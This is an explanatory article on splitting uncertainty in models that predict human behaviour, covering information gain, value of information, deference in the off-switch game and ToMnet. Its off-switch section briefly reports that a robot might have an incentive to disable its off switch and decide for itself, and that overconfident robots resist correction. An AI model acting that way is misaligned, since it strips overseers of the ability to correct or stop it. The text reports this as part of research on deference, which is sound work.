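# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in learned predictors of human behavior

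## Two reasons a prediction about a person can be uncertain

Uncertainty quantification, the study of how much confidence a prediction deserves, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Predictions of human behavior involve both. People don't always act the same way when a situation repeats, and the model usually has little evidence about what a particular person wants. Observing the person more, or asking them a question, can make up for the lack of evidence but cannot remove the variation in their behavior.

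Most trained predictors output a single probability that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction of 50% may describe a person with firm habits about whom the system has little data, or a person who has no preference either way. Separating the total uncertainty into these two parts matters in practice because only the epistemic part gives a reason to ask the person or defer to them.

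### What the predictors take in and put out

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the human ability to attribute mental states to other people. A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that takes a record of an agent's past behavior and a description of the present situation, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next act and, in some designs, for its goals or beliefs. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that a machine with a theory of mind should also explain why people act as they do, which pattern recognition alone cannot do. He describes Bayesian theory of mind as the mainstream treatment of uncertainty. In that approach, a program keeps a probability for each possible mental state and revises it as it observes new behavior.

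Other predictors forecast behavior without estimating mental states. A model of human choice takes a description of the options, such as the payoffs and odds of two gambles, and outputs the probability that a person picks each one. A model of human movement takes the recent positions of a pedestrian or driver, often with a map of the surroundings, and outputs a distribution over future paths.

A reward model also predicts human choice, though its output is a score that estimates how much people prefer a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons, in which human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The difference between two responses' scores converts into a probability that a person would choose one over the other, so the same question arises when that probability is near 50%.

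### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a person who is equally unsure whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but no realistic source of information would resolve the uncertainty about the coin.

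When a model predicts what a person will do, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the person's own randomness and would remain even if the model had full knowledge of their goals and habits. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's knowledge and would shrink with more relevant evidence. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

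Everyday English marks the difference to some extent, but a neural network's output of 0.9 on its own does not. According to *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011), speakers tend to say "I am 90% sure" about a gap in their own knowledge and "there's a 90% chance" about an event they regard as random.

Epistemic uncertainty about a person's next action has two parts. Uncertainty about the person concerns what this individual wants or tends to do, given the few actions seen so far, and observing more of their actions reduces it. Uncertainty about the weights concerns which trained network is right, given a finite training set drawn from many people, and more training data reduces it. A network trained on data from millions of customers may have very little uncertainty left about its weights and still have almost no evidence about a new customer. Machine learning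 research has mostly studied uncertainty about the weights. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this focus is too narrow for language models, whose uncertainty is often about what the user meant.

Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is useful when a system can refuse to act, delay or gather more information, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue is often the case. They accept the point, often made by Bayesians, that the distinction matters little when a system must act immediately on the information it has.

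### Entropy and the identity behind the split

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For possible acts a with probabilities p(a), the entropy in bits is

H[p(a)] = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

With two possible acts, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one act is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. A prediction that gives one act a 90% chance has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

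Let θ stand for the person's true tendencies, meaning everything lasting about them that bears on the act. An observer who is ignorant of θ can list the candidates, give each a probability p(θ) in the light of the acts seen so far, and average their predictions:

p(a) = Σ p(θ) p(a | θ)

This average is the posterior predictive. Its entropy divides exactly into two terms:

H[p(a)] = E[ H[p(a | θ)] ] + I(a; θ)

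The left side is the total uncertainty. The term E[H[p(a | θ)]] is the average entropy that would remain if the observer knew θ, so it is the aleatoric part. The term I(a; θ), the mutual information between the act and the tendencies, is the average amount by which knowing θ would lower the entropy of the prediction, so it is the epistemic part. It can never be negative, because an average of several distributions is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average. It is zero when all the candidates give the same prediction and grows as they disagree. Ignorance about θ therefore adds epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that it affects the prediction of the act. An observer who doesn't know someone's favorite color, for example, may predict what they drink just as well.

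Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ from seeing one act, which is the information gain of that act.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the labels "total", "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for these terms to work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, which built on earlier research into choosing informative experiments. The identity is a theorem, but the labels are open to dispute. The paper argues that the terms, when computed from finite data, can be poor estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Fox and Ülkümen also use the entropy of the prediction to measure aleatory uncertainty alone, whereas in the identity it is the total uncertainty.

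### Ana and Ben

Two customers of a café order either tea or coffee. Ana almost always orders the same drink, but the café has no record of which, so her chance of ordering tea is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. Ben has little preference, and his chance of ordering tea is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45. Averaging the two possibilities gives each customer a 50% chance of ordering tea, which is 1 bit of total uncertainty.

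The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain if the café learned which candidate was true. For Ana, that is the entropy of a 95-to-5 choice, about 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty. For Ben, it is the entropy of a 55-to-45 choice, about 0.993 bits, which leaves 0.007 bits.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Possible chances of tea | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.55 or 0.45 |
| Averaged prediction of tea | 0.50 | 0.50 |
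| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 0.286 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0.714 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Prediction after one observed order of tea | 0.905 | 0.505 |
| Chance of tea on five days running | 0.387 | 0.034 |

The predictions for Ana and Ben both start at 50%, but the last two rows show that they respond differently to evidence. One order of tea raises the probability that Ana is a tea drinker from 0.5 to 0.95, which raises the prediction for her next order to about 90%. One order of tea from Ben moves his prediction by only half a percentage point, and even perfect knowledge of his leaning would only take it to 55% or 45%.

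The five-day figures show why Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Ana's orders on different days are independent given her type, but not to an observer who doesn't know her type, because it affects all of them. A café that treated each order as an independent coin toss would put the chance of five teas in a row at about 3%, when it is nearly 39%. For Ben, the same assumption causes almost no error.

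Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point with a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely for the unknown coin, the probability of heads is one half for both coins, because averaging over the biases hides the ignorance. The identity gives an epistemic part of about 0.28 bits for the unknown coin. Ana's epistemic part is larger, even though the café has only two candidates for her, because the two candidates predict different orders, each almost with certainty.

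### From wants to choices

So far the chances of 0.95 and 0.55 are mere stipulations. The usual way to derive such figures from what a person wants is the Boltzmann choice model, which takes its form from statistical physics. It assumes that each option a has a reward r(a) for the person, and that the person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b

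The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely whatever the rewards, and as β grows, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best one. Mistakes are more common between options with similar rewards than between options with very different rewards, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

When there are only two options the formula reduces to

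P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(a) − r(b)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In their version, each item has a positive strength s, and a beats b with probability s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). Setting s equal to exp(β r) gives the expression above. Reward models commonly use it with β set to 1. Training then adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices under the formula. A response that scores one point above its rival has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points above has a 95% chance.

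In these terms, β times the difference in reward between tea and coffee is about 2.94 for Ana and 0.20 for Ben, and the café doesn't know the sign in either case. The size of the product determines how random the choice remains once the sign is known, and therefore how much there is to gain from learning it. The product can be small because Ben likes the two drinks almost equally, as in the example, or because he has a preference but orders carelessly.

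### The boundary depends on the model

Another possible reason for Ben's small product is that the model leaves out a cause of his orders, such as the weather. Suppose that five days in nine are cold where he lives, and that he orders one drink on 95% of cold days and the other on 95% of warm days. His overall rate of tea is 0.55 if tea is his cold-day drink and 0.45 if it is his warm-day drink. These are the two candidates from before, and a model without weather among its inputs will class 0.993 bits of his uncertainty as aleatoric.

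Now suppose the café also takes the weather into account. On a cold day, Ben's chance of ordering tea is either 0.95 or 0.05, but the café doesn't yet know which. The uncertainty about his order now splits the same way as Ana's, into 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.29 bits of aleatoric. Ben hasn't changed, and the prediction for a cold day is still 50%, but after seeing one order and that day's temperature, the café can predict his next order with about 90% confidence.

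Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect for classification in general. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when a second feature is added. Extra features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a richer model needs more data. They conclude that neither kind is absolute, and they quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who say the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Any figure for Ben's randomness therefore depends on the inputs used to describe him, and a reviewer needs the list of those inputs to interpret it.

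The choice of model also includes an assumption that θ is constant. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a run of tosses says little about a coin's bias if someone may swap the coin partway through. Similarly, if a customer gives up caffeine, a model that treats tastes as fixed may count the change as randomness, while one that allows tastes to drift can treat it as something to learn.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that some available experiment can reduce, so the split depends on which experiments are available. If the café can never observe the weather, its effect on Ben is random for all practical purposes. Their main example is a user who asks a language model to "Write a post announcing a new post-doc position" without specifying the length, audience or tone. Many users type nearly the same words but want different posts, and if the prompt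 is the only input, that variety looks like noise in the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that Hou and colleagues (2024) labeled this kind of uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user for clarification. The label conflicts with the proposal because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition. If the model can ask a clarifying question, the part of the uncertainty that the answer would remove is epistemic.

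## When asking or deferring is worth its cost

Asking a person a question takes up their time and attention, so a system has to weigh that burden against how much it expects the answer to improve its decision. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. The same comparison applies to deferring, where the system leaves the decision to the person.

### The value of a question

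Suppose a system must make a decision d before a person acts, and that its payoff is u(d, a) if the person then does a. Without asking, the system can only pick the decision with the highest average payoff under its current prediction. If it asks first and hears the answer y, it can revise the prediction and pick the best decision for the revised one. It can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers. The value of the question is the difference:

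V = E_y[ max_d E[u(d, a) | y] ] − max_d E[u(d, a)]

If V is greater than the cost of asking, the system should ask. V can't be negative as long as the system interprets answers correctly, because the system can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done without asking. If no possible answer would change the decision, V is zero.

Suppose the café starts making a drink before the customer reaches the counter, and that a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0. With no information, the café guesses right half the time for both Ana and Ben. If it asks what they ordered last time and makes that drink again, it guesses right with probability 0.905 for Ana and 0.505 for Ben, so the question is worth 0.405 for Ana and 0.005 for Ben. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, it is still worthwhile for Ana but produces a net loss of 0.095 for Ben. No other question about Ben's habits would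 be worth asking either, because even knowing his leaning perfectly would make the guess right only 55% of the time, a gain of 0.05.

These figures cover a single order. An answer about lasting tastes also helps with later orders, so even asking Ben would become worthwhile after 20 visits if the café had no other way to learn his leaning. But the café sees what he orders each time, so it can learn this without asking.

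### Information gain and BALD

To compute V, a designer has to specify the payoffs and work out the best decision after every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues point out that the payoffs may be unknown when the system is learning, or that one model may have to serve several purposes. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), they choose the question with the largest information gain instead. They call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The score of a question x is

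BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ]

This score is the epistemic term of the entropy identity, applied to the answer y. Subtracting the second term removes the person's own randomness, so the score is high when each candidate for θ gives a confident prediction of the answer but those predictions differ.

Writing the information gain in this form also saves computation. Calculating the expected fall in uncertainty about θ directly would require updating the belief about θ for every possible answer to every question. The BALD formula uses only the current belief, and for a question with two possible answers, each entropy depends on a single probability.

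An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, uses H[p(y | x)] alone. Houlsby and colleagues explain that this works when every question has equally noisy answers, because the noise then doesn't affect the ranking. When the noise varies, the rule keeps selecting questions whose answers are mostly random. A café using it to decide which customer to ask would calculate 1 bit of uncertainty for both Ana and Ben, while BALD scores Ana's question about a hundred times higher than Ben's.

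BALD ignores payoffs, so it can recommend a question that doesn't help with the decision. Suppose the café knows Ana's last order and considers asking about the one before. The answer would carry about 0.17 bits of information, but it wouldn't improve the café's guess about her next order. If the two orders match, the café keeps its guess. If they differ, the probability of each drink returns to 50%, so the café has no reason to change its guess.

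Houlsby and colleagues partly solve this problem by dividing the unknown quantities into those of interest and "nuisance" parameters, and counting only the information about those of interest. A café could use this method to learn which drink Ana likes without asking questions just to find out how consistently she orders it.

### Comparing two identical options

Robot designers often ask people which of two motions is better. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, studied how to choose these comparisons. They assumed that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and that the robot has to learn the weights.

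A leading method at the time was volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer will rule out as much as possible of the space of candidate weights. For a question with K options, its score comes to

1 − Σ p(q)²

where p(q) is the average predicted probability that the person picks option q. The score reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K, when the robot considers all the answers equally likely.

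A comparison between two copies of the same motion satisfies this condition perfectly. The person can only answer at random, so the robot learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this question is nevertheless an optimal choice under volume removal, and that its information gain is zero, the lowest possible value. Volume removal has the same fault as maximum entropy sampling, because its score counts the unpredictability of the answer without subtracting the part that comes from the person.

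Questions between nearly identical options cause a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car whose only information is that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half if the answer were reliable, but few people could tell the difference. Information gain subtracts the randomness in the person's answer, so it favors questions that the person can answer confidently.

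The researchers compared the two rules in simulations of a linear control system, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm. Information gain brought the learned weights close to the true ones faster in all four tasks, each repeated 100 times. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped volume removal, because identical options were then no longer optimal, but information gain still learned faster. The simulated users followed the same choice model the robot assumed, so these simulations don't show how the rules perform when that model is wrong.

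Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rules on people, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behavior the robot had learned through information gain. The samples are small, but the results agree with the theory.

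In the same paper, the robot scores each possible question by its information gain minus a cost, and it stops asking when even the best question has a negative score. The designer therefore has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. Using the value of information avoids this choice because it measures both the benefit and the cost of asking in payoffs.

### Triggers based on uncertainty and on value

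In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) assign a cost to interruptions by a robot that helps a person cook. The person states a vague preference, such as "something healthy", and begins to work. A language model proposes recipes that fit the person's words and actions and scores each one on its fit. The robot asks a question when the entropy over these recipes exceeds the cost of interrupting. This cost is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

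The robot multiplies this cost by the logarithm of the number of plausible goals, which is the largest entropy the goals could have. It therefore asks when the entropy exceeds a certain fraction of its maximum, so two equally likely recipes trigger a question as readily as twenty equally likely ones. When it asks, it picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy most. For example, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" would separate oatmeal from a parfait.

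The robot's uncertainty about the recipe is epistemic, since the person has one in mind. The entropy over goals is an upper limit on how much the robot can learn from an answer, but it doesn't measure whether the robot needs the answer yet. If every likely recipe starts with boiling water, the robot can boil the water and ask later.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions where the robot had no list of possible recipes, it took an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps per session without asking questions. When it could ask, it asked about two questions per session, and the average fell to 4.10 with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. Asking also raised the share of sessions in which the robot's leading guess about the recipe was right from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%. But the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their goals, and only three trials involved real people, so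 the study provides little evidence about how well the rule works when human behavior is random.

A system can instead decide whether to ask based on the value of information. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that asks a person to choose between two actions only if the expected improvement in its next action exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulator where people's preferences differed over lanes, speeds and following distances, this method achieved higher scores with fewer questions than a rival method that asked whenever the estimated value of the best action varied widely across the possible preferences.

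A weakness of the rival method may help explain the result. The value of an action can vary widely between possible preferences even when the same action is best for all of them, and in that case the answer would not change which action to choose.

Myers and colleagues simplify their calculation by assuming that the robot will ask no further questions on the same run. This can make a system stop asking too early. Once the café knows Ana's last order, learning one more past order would not improve its guesses, but learning two more would raise its rate of correct guesses from 0.905 to about 0.943, because it could then go with the majority of the three orders. If each question were little enough trouble, asking both would be worthwhile, but a system that plans only one question ahead would ask neither.

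### Deferring to a person

When a system defers, it lets the person's decision replace its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot considering an act whose worth to a human, U, it doesn't know for certain. The robot has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the act and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act worth U, the gain from deferring is

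Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the act is worth +1 or −1 with equal odds. Acting at once and switching off both average 0. A human who is always right allows the good act and blocks the bad one, so deferring gives +1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. A human who is right 75% of the time allows a good act 75% of the time and a bad act 25% of the time, so deferring averages 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the human decides by coin toss, deferring also averages 0.

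The gain from deferring also depends on how sure the robot already is. If it thinks the act has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.8, so deferring is worthwhile only if its expected payoff is higher.

| The human is right | Gain from deferring if the act has a 50% chance of being good | Gain from deferring if the act has a 90% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
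| 100% of the time | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | −0.40 |

When the stakes are equal, as here, deferring is better exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess. When the stakes are unequal, how reliable the human must be depends on what the robot would otherwise do. If the act has a 90% chance of being good but a bad act does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the robot would otherwise act, and deferring is better if the human is right more than about 64% of the time, compared with 90% under equal stakes. If the act is as likely to be bad as good and a bad act does 10 units of harm, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and the human must be right more than about 91% of the time, compared with 50% under equal stakes.

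Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human never leaves the robot worse off, and leaves it better off whenever it thinks the act could be either good or bad. They describe this as exactly analogous to the theorem that the value of information is never negative. A robot that is certain of the act's utility U, however, should defer only if the human is perfectly rational, because any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting on its own belief.

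For humans who sometimes err, they use the Boltzmann choice model, in which mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² β E[ π(U)(1 − π(U)) ] − |μ| Pr(C)

where Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the rationality parameter, so β = 0 means a perfectly rational human in their paper and a random one here.) The variance σ² is epistemic uncertainty about what the human wants, and it raises the gain. When the human chooses at random, β is 0, the positive term disappears and deferring only exposes the robot to arbitrary vetoes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

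In the simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew when it had more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, on the other hand, is hard to correct. This kind of deference depends on an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the predictor attributes that uncertainty to randomness in the person's behavior, the robot will defer too little.

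In a later version of the game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences from what the human communicates. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyzes this version and similarly finds that, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. This uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, as the table shows.

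The original game leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn U might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Following orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is a given, but a robot that takes repeated orders can learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate the human's preferences and acts on that estimate. The paper proves that full obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by occasionally disobeying.

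A less rational human makes more mistakes for the robot to correct, but also provides noisier evidence about their preferences. In the simulations, a robot that could disobey eventually gained a larger advantage over an obedient one when the human was less rational, but it took longer to do so.

These results assume that the robot's model contains exactly the features the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. This is like leaving the weather out of a model of Ben's orders, because a robot that can't represent the reason for an order may treat a sensible order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

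Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and for each one works out whether it would have followed that order if it had received it first. A robot that infers the preferences under which an order is most probable should almost always follow a first order. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

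### Limits of the epistemic rule

The rule that only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to ask is correct in one direction. If every candidate for θ makes the same prediction, learning θ can't change the prediction or any decision that depends on it. A small epistemic part also limits what a question can be worth. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that learning θ exactly can raise the expected payoff by at most about √(0.35 I), where I is the epistemic part in bits. For Ben, the limit is about 0.05, almost exactly what the café would gain by learning his leaning.

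A large epistemic part doesn't guarantee that a question is worth asking. If the café always brews both drinks, Ana's 0.71 bits don't affect what it does. Uncertainty about the weights is also epistemic, but asking one customer about their habits does little to show which trained network is right.

The rule can also mislead if the model leaves out something the person knows. A model of Ben's lasting tastes treats his orders as random, but he may have decided what to drink by the time he reaches the door. Asking about his habits is worth at most 0.05. Asking what he wants today could raise the café's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to nearly 1, which would justify a cost of 0.1. Uncertainty about his intention is aleatoric given only his lasting tastes, but it is epistemic for a café that can ask him. A designer who uses the split to decide when to ask should include in θ everything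 the available questions could reveal, including passing intentions.

Research on clarifying questions for language models shows how confusing the labels can become. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, consider questions such as "Who is the president of this country?" Their method generates several possible clarifications C, such as a statement that the country is the US, and collects the model's answers y to each clarified version. They then divide the entropy of the combined answers:

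H[p(y)] = I(y; C) + E[ H[p(y | C)] ]

The formula has the same form as the identity for θ, but the labels are reversed. Hou and colleagues call I(y; C) aleatoric, because better training wouldn't reveal which country the user meant, and treat the remaining entropy as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They advise users to make the request more specific when the aleatoric part is high.

For a system that can ask the user, however, I(y; C) is the expected information gain from the clarification. A high "aleatoric" score from this method is therefore a reason to ask, though a reviewer could misread it as a sign that asking is pointless. It is safer to check which quantity the formula averages over, and whether anyone available could supply it, than to rely on the label.

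Aleatoric uncertainty may give no reason to ask, but it still affects what the system should do. Suppose a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping into the road, and no question or further observation would improve the prediction. Suppose also that a collision has a loss of 100, slowing down has a loss of 1, and slowing down prevents the collision. The car should slow down, because its expected loss is 5 if it keeps its speed and 1 if it slows down. The choice of speed depends on the total uncertainty, whatever its source.

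### Expected loss in place of two labels

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to replace the two categories with quantities that come directly from the decision. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action:

h[p] = min_d E[ ℓ(d, a) ]

where ℓ(d, a) is the loss if the system decides d and the person does a. The benefit of new data is the expected fall in h once the system has learned from it. When the system updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning, this expected reduction is the same as the value of information. For the café, where a wrong guess costs 1, h is simply the chance of guessing wrong.

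| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss after learning one past order | 0.095 | 0.495 |
| Expected loss with full knowledge of their tendencies | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reduction from one past order | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| Reduction from full knowledge | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Entropy is the special case of h that applies when the system must report a probability for each act and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the act that occurred. If the system instead predicts a number and its loss is the squared error, h is the variance. The right measure of uncertainty can therefore differ between two systems with the same beliefs about a person.

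In this approach, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, how the system learns from data, and how it collects the data. Asking Ben about his habits and asking him about today's order are different ways of collecting data, so they reduce uncertainty by different amounts. This explains his case without a dispute over which uncertainty to call epistemic or aleatoric.

Fully dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts requires infinite data. The paper therefore recommends estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. Even this estimate relies on the model's simulation of possible answers. If Ana ordered her favorite drink only 60% of the time, the café would still expect to gain 0.405 from asking about her last order, but would actually gain 0.02.

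In the paper's experiments, choosing training data by BALD led to better predictions than choosing by entropy alone, even though BALD was often the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. The suggested explanation is that BALD estimates how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters, which is closer to what a system needs when it picks one question at a time. Both BALD and the expected reduction in loss depend on how the system's prediction would change with the answer, which can't be worked out from a single averaged probability.

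## What a trained predictor's output hides

A café chain with records of many customers could train a neural network to take a customer's past orders and output a probability for each drink, without anyone having to list the customers' possible tastes by hand. Such a network is a meta-learned predictor, meaning it trains on many individuals and can then adapt to a new one from a few observations, without retraining. If training goes well, its output approaches the posterior predictive.

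### Log-loss and the posterior predictive

Most such networks are trained to minimize log-loss. If the network gives probability q to the action the person then takes, its loss is −log q, which is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, so loss and entropy are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose the training data describe 10,000 customers like Ana, half with a 95% chance of ordering tea on any visit and half with a 5% chance. About 5,000 of them order tea on their first visit. Most of these are tea drinkers, so about 4,525 of the 5,000 order tea again on their second visit. The network receives the same record for all 5,000, a single order of tea, so it has to give them all the same prediction q. Its average loss on this group is

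−0.905 log q − 0.095 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.905. Bayes' rule gave the same figure for Ana. The network reaches it without calculating the probability that anyone is a tea drinker, because the frequencies in the data already reflect it.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Each training example comes from a person with tendencies θ, who turns up with probability P(θ) and produces a sequence of acts x with probability P(x | θ). The network gives the sequence a probability q(x), and its expected loss is

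Σ P(θ) Σ P(x | θ) [−log q(x)] = −Σ P(x) log q(x)

where P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ) is the average over the population. The loss depends on the acts but not on θ, so θ drops out of the right side. What remains is the entropy of P(x) plus a gap that is zero only when q(x) = P(x). The best possible network therefore predicts each act with the posterior predictive, given the acts so far.

Averaging over θ removes the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Many different populations have the same average, and log-loss scores only the average. For a person's first order, a predictor trained on a population of Anas and one trained on a population of Bens will both output a 50% chance of tea, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.693 nats for both. Checking calibration doesn't distinguish the populations either, because half the first orders are tea in both. More data or a larger network only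 brings the output closer to the same average, so the networks in an ensemble will all give nearly the same output.

The output can also stay the same while the epistemic part changes. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. The ideal predictor counts heads and tails, and gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). This probability is one half both before the first toss and after four heads and four tails, but the epistemic part falls from 0.28 bits to 0.07. Plots of the network's memory states closely resembled a grid of such counts. The memory thus held information about the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty that was missing from the output, and some methods try to recover it.

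The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor, the training set is large, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. For records unlike those in training, such as much longer ones, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

### The ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) used this kind of training to predict the behavior of other agents. Their theory-of-mind network, ToMnet, observes agents in small grid mazes with walls and objects. At each step, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

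The ToMnet consists of three networks trained together. The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and, in the basic design, adds these vectors. The sum, called the character embedding, represents the agent's lasting traits. The mental-state net takes the character embedding and the agent's moves so far in the current episode, and produces a second vector that represents the agent's current mental state. The prediction net takes both vectors and the current layout of the maze. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action and, in most of the experiments, for which objects the agent will consume and where it will spend its time.

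The ToMnet's loss for predicting an agent's next action is the negative log of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the trained weights to a prior over agents and the embedding of an agent to a posterior about that agent. But the embedding is a list of numbers with no stated probabilities, and the ToMnet has no output that measures how much uncertainty about the agent remains.

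In one variant, the character net produced a normal distribution instead of a single vector. Some agents couldn't see the maze, so their behavior gave no evidence about which object they preferred. For these agents, the part of the distribution that represented the preferred object stayed at its default. The spread therefore responded to missing evidence, but it also depended on a penalty weight that the researchers chose, so it isn't a calibrated measure of uncertainty about the agent.

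All the agents were simulated. Some acted at random, some planned perfectly with full knowledge of the maze, and others were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The paper leaves comparison with human judgments to future work.

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) extended the design to teams in a simulated cooking task. Its character net averages the vectors from past episodes instead of adding them, so the number of episodes can vary. This makes uncertainty harder to estimate, because five identical episodes have the same average as one, although they are stronger evidence. Sequeira and colleagues also trained the network to predict whether each weight in a teammate's reward function is positive, negative or zero. The spread of that prediction is epistemic, since the weights are fixed facts about the teammate. This training requires agents whose rewards the designer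 already knows, so it can't be done with people.

### Two populations of random agents

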